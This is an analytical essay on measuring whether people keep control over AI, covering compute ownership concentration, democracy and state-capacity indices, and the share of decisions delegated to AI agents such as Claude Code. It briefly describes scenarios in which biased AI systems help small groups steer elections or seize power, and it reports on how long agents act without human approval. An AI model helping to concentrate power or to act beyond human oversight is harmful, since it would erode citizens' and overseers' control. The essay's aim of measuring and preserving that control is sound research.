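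The mild reading also depends on counting all the chips in the world, including many that nobody else can rent. Meta, for example, has no cloud business. Suppose a developer needs a million H100-equivalents from a single supplier. Only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle both rent out chips and own that many. Together they own 12 million, with shares of 42, 29, 21 and 8 percent, which gives an HHI of about 3,090 and an effective number of 3.2. This calculation somewhat overstates concentration, because developers can combine suppliers, but it is closer to the position of a frontier developer whose supplier has just refused to provide chips. A startup that needs a thousand chips could choose among dozens of smaller cloud companies.

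### Four kinds of control over one data centre

xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, runs a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. By May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its rival Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This one building shows why four quantities need separate measures.

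| Quantity | In the case of Colossus 1 | The choice it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | SpaceX | Whether a developer that one owner turns away can rent from another |
| Use | Anthropic | Who can train and run large models, and how much compute is left for everyone else |
| Legal jurisdiction | United States | Whether citizens can regulate or stop the work through their government |
| Power to cut supply | SpaceX, by ending or breaking the contract | Whether people who rely on a model can lose it because of someone else's decision |

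The deal did not change SpaceX's ownership share, but it moved compute from one frontier developer to another, equal to about half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025.

Ownership and use differ even more at the largest companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its lab, Google DeepMind, was using only about 1.6 million. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to products such as recommender systems. OpenAI, which owned very little hardware, was using about 1.7 million.

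### How much the frontier developers use

Those usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also puts Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's lab at 1 million and SpaceX's at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. DeepMind's range is 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

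The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch had concluded that these five developers, which have the most compute, probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share depends on how long chips take to install. Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running, and the five used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share is 51 percent. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, so the share was probably below half, though perhaps only slightly.

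OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute is likely to grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch, the two companies start with 20 percent between them and expand a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending is not the same as computing power, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Still, the comparison suggests that use is becoming more concentrated.

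People could lose choices even if chip ownership doesn't change. If two developers outbid a hospital for the rented chips on which it runs an open-weight model, the hospital loses its fallback, but the ownership HHI stays at 1,265.

### Who could cut the supply

An owner's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of its power over one developer, as Anthropic's dependence on Amazon shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. That capacity was about 40 percent of the compute Anthropic was using. If Anthropic also used all of an Amazon site in Mississippi, which is likely but less certain, the two sites supplied nearly 60 percent. Amazon could therefore have taken away around half of Anthropic's compute, though it owned only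 an eighth of the world's.

A better indicator of this danger would be the largest share of each developer's compute that any one supplier could withdraw, and how long the developer would need to replace it. It should also distinguish chips that a developer can assign as it likes from chips on which a cloud company runs the developer's models for its own customers. Epoch notes that a developer may be unable to move the second kind to research. In that case, the developer couldn't use those chips for an urgent safety investigation, for example, even if it pays for them.

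Further up the supply chain, far fewer companies could say no. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an HHI for several of the steps needed to make an advanced AI chip:

- High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, scores 4,174. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it.
- Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into a working chip, scores 8,100. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of it.
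- Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, scores 10,000. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines.

The effective numbers are 2.4, 1.2 and 1. The score for packaging is 90 squared, a minimum that includes only TSMC's share and treats its rivals' shares as negligible. The scores also understate how much depends on TSMC, because it makes the most advanced processors as well. Taiwan makes 92 percent of those processors, so a single disruption there could stop two essential steps at once.

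*Artificial Intelligence* argues that these chokepoints threaten the supply itself, whereas the usual worry about monopolies is high prices. If a metal makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent, but if nobody will sell the metal, the chip can't be made. Gallium is one such metal. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, which gives an HHI of 9,804. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

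Denying a country advanced inputs can also hold back its whole industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, under US export controls, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

A refusal by an upstream supplier takes effect much more slowly than one by a cloud company. Anthropic would lose compute immediately if Amazon closed its Indiana campus to it, whereas chips already in data centres would keep running if ASML stopped selling machines. A company cut off from new chips would instead fall behind as others added theirs. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that kept all its chips but received no new ones that year would have finished with about a third of its former share. That leaves some time to negotiate or find another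 source, but building a rival to ASML would surely take much longer than a year.

### Where the chips are

Estimates of which governments could regulate AI compute depend on whether each chip is assigned to the country where its owner is headquartered or the country where it is located. The estimates for the United States and China also vary with the unit and method of measurement.

| What the estimate measures | United States (percent) | China (percent) |
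| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership by headquarters, end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | at least 78 | just over 5 |
| The same ownership data, in gigawatts | not given | about 11 |
| Where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72 | about 10 |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75 | 15 |

The US figure in the first row is the combined share of the seven companies in the ownership table, all American. The gigawatt figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. China's share is twice as large when measured in gigawatts, probably because the chips its companies own do less computing per watt.

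The third row may be the best guide to where compute is located, because Epoch built it from customs records and included the chips that China makes for itself. It differs from the first row partly because the first row leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 to the first row would raise China's share of ownership to between 8 and 9 percent.

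The fourth row, from Epoch AI, covers only clusters that researchers have found. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data, advise reading the figures for the amount of Chinese compute as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The estimate of China's share, however, could be too high or too low, because the data also miss American chips. Lists of the biggest sites cover even less. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the top 60, but the sites Epoch tracks amount to about 27 percent of deployed compute.

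If the third row is right, the HHI for compute by country is at least 72² + 10², or about 5,280, so the effective number of countries is at most 1.9. The HHI by headquarters is at least 6,100. Compute, like frontier development, is therefore much more concentrated by country than by company.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that neither location nor headquarters proves that a government is in control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four, while its own firms hold one. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. An ownership table would list only the American company, even though Malaysia could cut off the electricity, the US government could put pressure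 on the owner, and the developer would decide what to train until either government acted.

Governments also can't regulate chips if they don't know where they are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. US policymakers are increasingly interested in verifying where chips are, which would help them enforce export controls. If governments published the verified locations, the country figures would also be more reliable.

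Spreading compute more widely, like increasing the number of developers, could make a halt in AI development harder to enforce. *Artificial Intelligence* cites researchers who consider compute unusually easy to govern, partly because so few companies can make the chips. But whoever controls the chip supply can also make decisions for everyone else. US export controls, for example, give Americans more say over how fast China's AI industry grows and leave people in China with less. A worldwide concentration figure doesn't capture that difference, so anyone using compute concentration as an indicator should specify whose choices it is meant to track.

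## Read the indices of state capacity and democracy

The US government has legal authority over every frontier developer and most of the world's AI chips. Americans can use that authority to change course only if voters can replace or restrain the people who hold it and the government can carry out its decisions. Political scientists have measured these two conditions for decades, as democracy and state capacity. But the main indices weren't designed with AI in mind, and a country's scores could stay high while its citizens lost much of their influence.

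### How V-Dem turns expert opinions into scores

The most detailed democracy data come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem records some plain facts, such as election dates, and asks experts to rate things that nobody can look up, such as how much journalists censor themselves. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country and year, and wants three of the five to be citizens or permanent residents. It keeps the experts' names secret, partly because some governments have reasons to influence the ratings.

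V-Dem's experts choose between answers described in words. For example, the answers to a question about election violence by civilians run from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (peaceful). Two experts may choose different answers for the same level of violence, so averaging the raw answers would mix differences between experts with differences between countries. V-Dem separates the two with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Its model assumes that violence has a true level on a continuous scale and that each expert has their own cut-offs between adjacent answers. It estimates those cut-offs, and each expert's reliability, from how the experts agree and disagree.

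This works only if experts from different countries rate some of the same things. About 12 percent of them rate more than one country over time, and many also rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Suppose an expert on Kenya rates it 2 and an expert on Peru rates it 1. If the Kenya expert gives a vignette a 3 and the Peru expert gives it a 2, the Peru expert probably just rates more harshly, and the two countries may be equally violent. V-Dem publishes a best estimate with a range, which widens when the experts disagree or when few answered.

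The model can correct for differences between experts, but it has much less information to use if they all become more pessimistic at once.

V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines five components, each between 0 and 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X).

Index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

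The first half is a product, so a zero on any component makes it zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength in one component can partly make up for weakness in another. A country with completely fraudulent elections and perfect scores on everything else would get 0 for the product and 0.75 for the average, so its index would be 0.375.

For example, *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), gives the United States 0.91 for freedom of association and 0.73 for freedom of expression in 2025. With those figures, full marks for suffrage and elected officials, and an assumed 0.9 for clean elections, the formula gives 0.74, which matches the published score. If freedom of expression had stayed at its 2023 level of 0.94, the result would have been 0.85. About a quarter of that difference comes from the average and the rest from the product, so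 a large fall in one component lowers the score a lot even when elections are clean.

The report mostly uses a second index, for liberal democracy, which adds a component L for checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. If P is the electoral index, then

Liberal index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose the odd exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and perfect checks would get exactly 0.5.

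### What the 2026 report found

V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18.

The classification divides a continuous scale in two, and 21 countries were so close to the line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. Indonesia and Mexico, both just on the autocratic side, have about 5 percent of the world's people between them, so reclassifying them as democracies would cut the share of people living in autocracies from 74 percent to about 69 percent.

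The liberal index has fallen back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. Weighting by population seems better for measuring how much choice people have, although it lets a few countries such as India and the United States drive the trend.

In a commentary that Nord and colleagues printed with their report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say they think the report overstates the decline. They point out that the country average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change that year. But over ten years, 48 countries got significantly worse and 15 got significantly better. Annual changes are harder to detect because the score of a typical country in the middle of the scale has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and one year of gradual decline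 is usually smaller than that. Anyone who waits for a significant annual change will therefore miss a slow loss until it has been going on for years.

The United States was the big exception. Its liberal index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's American data, which go back to 1789. Its score for the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61. This matters well beyond the United States, because a weaker Congress is less able to pass a law halting the frontier developers over the president's objections, or to check a president who misuses such a law.

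The American election scores didn't fall, because V-Dem rescores elections only in years when a country holds one, so the 2025 scores describe the November 2024 election. If V-Dem gave the 2026 midterms a clean elections score of 0.7 and nothing else changed, the electoral index would fall from 0.74 to 0.65 and the liberal index to about 0.50.

### The dispute over whether democracy is declining

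Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined much worldwide. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked at objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They considered two explanations for why expert ratings differ from these indicators. Experts might be biased, for example because everyone around them believes that democracy is in trouble, or leaders might have switched to subtler undemocratic tactics that don't show up in election results.

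V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on what one means by democracy, and that a narrow set of indicators measures a narrow concept. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, had recorded 17 years of gradual decline. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, it also attributed the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used. Little and Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of their critics disputed the central finding that measures of electoral competition had not declined.

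Objective indicators are hard to bias, but they can miss a lot. Suppose voters became angrier about prices, so that fair elections would have removed 40 percent of incumbents in one decade and 50 percent in the next. If 40 percent lost in both decades, turnover would look stable even though incumbents had found a way to protect themselves. Expert ratings can pick up that journalists are being intimidated or a court is being packed before this changes any election result, but nobody can rule out that a mood shared among the experts has biased their ratings. A guide from the academic consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) describes the same trade-off and adds a third kind of evidence, data on individual events, which show in detail how erosion happens but are hard to add up across countries.

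V-Dem's data help narrow the disagreement. The principal investigators split the electoral index into its components and found that, in countries that still hold regular elections, the average score for clean elections has been flat over the past decade. The decline began with freedom of expression and association. More recently the score for elected officials has also fallen, mostly because of coups in places such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar. The experts therefore agree with Little and Meng about elections. If they were simply gloomy about everything, they would probably have marked elections down too. This doesn't completely settle the matter, because gloom can affect ratings of self-censorship more than ratings of elections, which are constrained by facts such as who won.

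Voters in most countries with regular elections can probably still remove a government about as easily as a decade ago, but in many of these countries it has probably become harder to criticise the government or organise against it. How much harder is uncertain. For a single country, checkable events can resolve some of this uncertainty. For example, Nord and colleagues report that in the United States, the president signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor, and that he fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

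### Measuring what a state can do

State capacity is even harder to observe than democracy. The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman treat it as a latent variable, meaning one that can't be measured directly but affects things that can. They distinguish the capacity to raise revenue, to keep order and to administer policy. Their data include tax revenue, the size of the armed forces and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. Their model assumes that each indicator reflects capacity plus some noise, estimates how closely each one follows the others, and finds the level of capacity that best accounts for all of them. It can still estimate capacity when a country lacks some of the data, but with a wider margin of error.

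The published series ends in 2015, so it can serve only as a baseline. Anyone extending it would also have to account for AI breaking the link between an indicator and capacity. A government that replaced half its soldiers with autonomous weapons might become much better at coercion, but its capacity score would fall if the model had been fitted to past data in which more soldiers went with more capacity.

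The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are more current. They combine many surveys and expert assessments into six scores, and the "government effectiveness" score is the closest to state capacity. On the traditional scale, most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5, and each score has a standard error. Suppose two countries score 0.5 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. Their 90 percent ranges overlap (0.17 to 0.83 and −0.13 to 0.53), so it would be unwise to say which government is more effective, even if the countries are far apart in the ranking.

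The traditional scale also sets the world average to zero every year. If AI made all governments more capable by the same amount, or made them all equally dependent on a few suppliers, no government's score would change.

### Capable states and accountable states

A strong state can have many options while its citizens have few. The table classifies four countries by both conditions and gives each country's 2025 V-Dem liberal democracy score, with one standard deviation. The capacity ratings are rough judgements, but few specialists would dispute them for these countries.

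| | Citizens can hold the government to account | Citizens mostly cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High state capacity | Denmark (0.88 ± 0.04) | China (0.04 ± 0.01) |
| Low state capacity | Timor-Leste (0.55 ± 0.06) | South Sudan (0.06 ± 0.02) |

China's government could probably restrict AI within its borders quickly, but its citizens have no reliable way to make it do so or to stop it from using AI against them. Voters in Timor-Leste could elect a party that promised to regulate AI, but the government would struggle to find anyone able to inspect a model. South Sudan's people have no reliable way to influence their government, which would also struggle to regulate AI. Danes are in the best position of the four because they can elect a government that is able to regulate AI, although they can't vote on what an American developer trains.

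Many countries are hard to classify. Singapore has one of the world's most capable governments and a liberal democracy score of 0.36. It scores 0.77 for civil liberties and checks on the executive but only 0.14 for citizens' participation. The United States may be losing both state capacity and democracy. Its democracy score has fallen, and Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025.

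Measures of democracy and state capacity also overlap. V-Dem's liberal component includes a rating of how rigorous and impartial the public administration is, which partly reflects state capacity. Some of the correlation between democracy and capacity scores therefore comes from how researchers built the scores.

### When governments need their citizens less

Elections are only one reason governments pay attention to people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments also need their citizens' work, taxes and military service, and that this need may do more than voting to keep states serving citizens' interests. A government that wants a productive workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and most of what any government does, including collecting taxes, relies on people cooperating without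 constant force.

AI could weaken each of these ties:

- As workers, people can strike, and a government that depends on their skills has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI systems do most of the work, a strike costs the government little.
- As taxpayers, people fund the state, which gives them a claim on how it spends the money. If most revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, the government has more reason to please those companies than to please voters.
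- As soldiers and police officers, people can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government has to avoid enraging the population it recruits from. Autonomous weapons don't refuse for reasons of conscience, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it starts.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Citizens tend to take less part in politics when their government doesn't need to tax them, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

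In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might look to people living through it. At present, anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many other people to cooperate. A small group with enough AI workers might not. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties still pick the candidates, but with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the biggest handouts, and people are content because they are getting richer. The elections are real, but a few oligarchs decide the most important questions, including foreign policy and investment.

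There are good reasons to doubt that the need for citizens matters this much, because the vote also gives people some power of its own. Retired people mostly don't work or serve in the army, and in many countries they receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and a liberal democracy score of 0.85. Timor-Leste funds most of its public spending from a petroleum fund, and V-Dem finds that its democracy has improved steadily since independence.

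These examples are less reassuring than they look. Pensioners share their political rights with workers, whom the state still needs, and it would be hard to take the vote from pensioners alone. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Both countries also still need people to staff their governments and armies, whereas AI might remove all three ties at once. No country has been in that position, so the historical evidence can't settle the question. Hadshar herself thinks AI tools might help large numbers of people coordinate, which could make the majority more powerful than before.

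None of this has gone very far yet. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US economic output at around 60 percent, where it has been for over a century.

### How the indices would respond

None of the five components in V-Dem's electoral formula measures whether the government needs its citizens. If a country scored 0.95 on all of them, its index would be 0.86 whether taxes on wages funded all of the government's budget or none of it. The capacity indices have a worse problem, because giving the state's work to AI could raise them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and better public services, all of which raise a capacity score.

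The table gives the likely effect of four changes on each kind of score.

| Change | Democracy score | Capacity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems replace most tax inspectors and do the job better | None | Rises |
| Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | None | None, or rises with revenue |
| Parliament passes AI-drafted laws without real scrutiny | Might fall, if experts notice | None |
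| Police use AI to prevent peaceful protests | Falls | Might rise |

V-Dem would probably register the last change, and perhaps the third. Its definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, so experts could lower a country's score if they believed that oligarchs were making the decisions. But they would be responding to what the government or the oligarchs had already done. The second change frees a government to ignore people, and the government could have that freedom for years before using it.

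### Three measures to add

**Labour taxes as a share of government revenue** would most directly track the fiscal tie between a government and its workers. Statisticians would add up income tax on wages, payroll taxes and social contributions, then divide by all government revenue, including oil income and dividends. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars, half of it from labour, and then a new tax on AI profits raises another 50 billion. Workers pay as much as before, but their share falls from 50 to 33 percent, so a general strike threatens a third of revenue instead of half.

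Governments already publish most of the necessary data, but the share can mislead. If a government cut income tax and raised sales tax, the share would fall even though people were still funding the government. Adding all sales tax would overcorrect, because people who live on state benefits pay it with money the government gave them. The best version would count only the sales tax that people pay out of their earnings, which statisticians would have to estimate. The share could also stay high because a few thousand very well-paid engineers were paying most of the tax, which would leave ordinary workers with little leverage. Statisticians should therefore also publish how many people pay most of the tax.

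**Technical staff at AI oversight bodies.** A government can't regulate an AI system that none of its own employees understand. The count should include only employees who could test a frontier model themselves, not lawyers, policy advisers or staff on loan from developers. The total is more informative when compared with the number of developers and major models the body has to oversee.

This measures effort more than results. Fifty excellent engineers can't do much without access to the models and enough compute to run tests. The right number may also change as AI improves, because a body that uses AI for testing could do more with fewer people. But its judgement would then depend on the kind of system it is supposed to judge, so a fall in staff numbers would be hard to interpret. A better test would be to hide a known flaw in a model and see whether the body's staff can find it without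 the developer's help.

**Legal power to obtain information or halt a system.** Lawyers could answer the same questions for every country:

- Can a public body demand a developer's safety records, including those for models that only the developer's own staff use?
- Can it test those models itself?
- Can it order a company to withdraw a product, and can it also order the company to stop training a model or using it internally?
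- How quickly can it act, and who can overrule it?
- Has it ever used these powers?

Of the three measures, this one is the most clearly linked to retained choice, since a government without the legal power to stop a system would have to pass a new law first. The questions about withdrawal and training need separate answers. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and have them restricted or withdrawn from the European market. That protects European customers, but it wouldn't stop an American company from training the next model in Texas. Voluntary access, like the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators, shouldn't count as a legal power, because the company can end it.

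A legal power may also be useless in practice. An agency with clear authority to switch off a system might be reluctant to do so if hospitals rely on it. A power to halt AI can also be misused. Hadshar points out that government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs. The same halt power gives citizens more choice in Denmark than in China, so the answers need to be read alongside the accountability scores.

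### Readiness to adopt AI is not the ability to refuse it

Several organisations already rank countries on AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2024 edition covered the government itself, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Both indices are designed to measure how well placed a country is to benefit from AI.

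A country that wants to refuse AI, or to stop using a particular system, needs other things: staff who can still do the work, a contract it can end, another supplier, and a law that lets it refuse. The two tax offices described earlier both leave their audits to an AI system, but only one still employs auditors. Fast networks, good data and a national AI strategy would give both offices the same readiness score. If the office with auditors dismissed them and spent the savings on better data systems, its score would rise, even though it could no longer go back to doing its own audits.

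Some components of AI readiness help a country both to adopt AI and to refuse it. Skilled officials can install a system and can also tell a minister if it isn't working, and the IMF's regulation category includes laws that might help a country restrict AI. But a single readiness score combines these with broadband and innovation, so a country could rise in the ranking without gaining any power to refuse AI.

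A low readiness score doesn't show that a country is free to refuse AI, either. A poor country with little infrastructure might run its benefits system on a foreign company's AI because it never had enough staff to run one by hand. It would rank near the bottom on readiness but be unable to switch the system off.

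## Estimate the share of decisions delegated to AI

An AI system that nobody can switch off is a much bigger problem if it makes most of a government's important decisions than if it only sorts its mail. Nobody has measured what share of any country's decisions AI makes. The published figures either cover one company's customers or count something other than decisions, such as firms that use AI or code written by AI.

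### What counts as a decision

For counting purposes, a decision is a choice between at least two options that a person or office has the authority to make and whose outcome is recorded. The definition requires a record because an analyst can count the loans a bank refused but not the ones its staff briefly thought about offering.

Analysts also have to define what counts as one decision before they look at any data. A mortgage can count as one decision (whether to lend) or as five (whether to lend, how much, at what rate, for how long and on what evidence). If a person decides whether to lend and AI decides the rest, the delegated share is zero under the first definition and 80 percent under the second.

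AI can also be involved in a decision to different degrees.

| Degree | What happens to a benefit claim | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | An official reads the file and decides | 0 |
| AI informs | AI summarises the file, and an official decides | 0.25 |
| AI recommends | AI proposes a refusal, which takes effect only if an official agrees | 0.5 |
| AI acts unless stopped | AI's refusal takes effect on Friday unless an official objects | 0.75 |
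| AI acts alone | AI refuses the claim and sends the letter | 1 |

The order of the degrees is easy to defend, but the equal spacing is only a convention. The scale also records the formal arrangement, so recommendations score 0.5 even if officials accept all of them.

If w is the weight of a decision, meaning how much is at stake in it, and d is its degree of delegation, then

Delegated share = the sum of (w × d) / the sum of w

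Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions in a week. An AI system acting alone settles 950 claims for travel refunds of $20 each. Officials settle the other 50 claims, for disability payments of $3,420 each, without any AI. By count, AI settles 95 percent of the decisions. Weighted by money, it settles

(950 × 20 × 1 + 50 × 3,420 × 0) / (950 × 20 + 50 × 3,420) = 19,000 / 190,000 = 10 percent

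Now suppose the office lets the AI system recommend an answer on disability claims. The weighted share rises from 10 to 55 percent, but the share by count rises only from 95 to 97.5 percent, so anyone who watched only the count would hardly notice the biggest change the office made.

The 55 percent figure depends heavily on the value assigned to a recommendation. A value of 0.25 would give 32.5 percent, and 0.75 would give 77.5 percent. Anyone who publishes the share should therefore also publish how much of the weight falls at each degree of delegation. Here, AI acts alone on 10 percent of the money and recommends on 90 percent, and neither figure depends on the value assigned to a recommendation.

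The amount of money involved is the easiest weight to collect for each decision, but it gives no weight to a decision to take a child into care. The number of people affected and how hard the decision is to reverse are reasonable alternatives, and it would be sensible to report the share under more than one weighting.

Somebody also decided that the AI system could pay $20 refunds without asking. That decision governs all 950 refunds, and an official who can change the rule tomorrow still has a lot of choice over them. Researchers should estimate the delegated share separately for decisions about rules, just as they should separate decisions about goals from decisions about means.

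### Who decides in conversations with Claude

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closest to measuring the share of decisions delegated to AI. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for handing programming work to an AI agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run.

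A combined share would depend on how much weight planning and execution decisions each get. If a session had 3 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, Claude would make about 75 percent of them. If each planning decision counted ten times as much as an execution decision, Claude's share would be 55 percent.

Anthropic gives the split only as an average for the whole period, so the figure doesn't show whether it changed over time. The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as automated jobs that call the agent, although this makes up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there, so their share of planning across all uses of the tool is probably below 70 percent.

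The Anthropic Economic Index covers many more kinds of work, but it classifies whole conversations. It has five types, in two groups:

- Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task, and feedback loops, in which the user asks for changes to the result ("make it more casual").
- Augmentation covers task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop something together, validation, in which Claude checks the user's work, and learning.

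On Claude.ai, the consumer website, augmentation made up 53 percent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Automation is more common on the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use there as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. The API figure had fallen sharply by February, according to the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026).

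The five types describe how a conversation goes, which is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, so the 53 percent share for augmentation does not mean that people make 53 percent of the decisions on Claude.ai. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) uses a request to translate a document as its example of a directive conversation, so translation counts as automation. But Anthropic also rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 in that edition, and translations are among the outputs with the lowest ratings. A conversation in which someone asks Claude to check a plan for leaving their job counts as augmentation, even if the person then does whatever Claude advises.

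The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between November and February, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, which suggests less delegation, but users also gave Claude more autonomy. Changes in who uses the site, and for what, make the trend harder to interpret. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations, and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because some students were on holiday. On the API, Claude Code splits programming work into small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks, so the fall in automation may not mean that companies delegated less.

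Comparing the same work across products is more informative. Anthropic found that producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, its agent for office work, but only one human prompt in a Claude Code session. Across all conversations, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and about two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. People who move from chat to agents may therefore hand over many more decisions without changing what they work on.

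All these logs leave out people who use another company's AI or none at all. Claude's users also differ a lot from the general workforce. In the survey that Anthropic links to its logs, only 12 percent of respondents are women, and about 30 percent work in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for 4 percent of US employment.

### How long agents work without a person

Programmers using Claude Code can approve each action or let the agent proceed by itself. On the scale above, an agent that waits for approval only recommends. With automatic approval, an agent whose user is watching acts unless stopped, and one whose user is away acts alone.

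Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for problems. That might leave them with as much control as before, so higher automatic approval doesn't by itself show a loss of choice.

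The study also measured how long Claude works in each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Time is a rough proxy for delegation, because a faster model can make the same decisions in less time.

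Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made through its API. Each call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Both figures are shares of actions, so a programming job with 300 small file edits counts 300 times as much as one email that commits a company to a contract. A person appeared to be involved in 67 percent of calls in complex work and 87 percent in the simplest work, so a figure weighted by stakes would probably be below 73 percent. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later inside a customer's own systems, so human involvement could be more common than these figures suggest.

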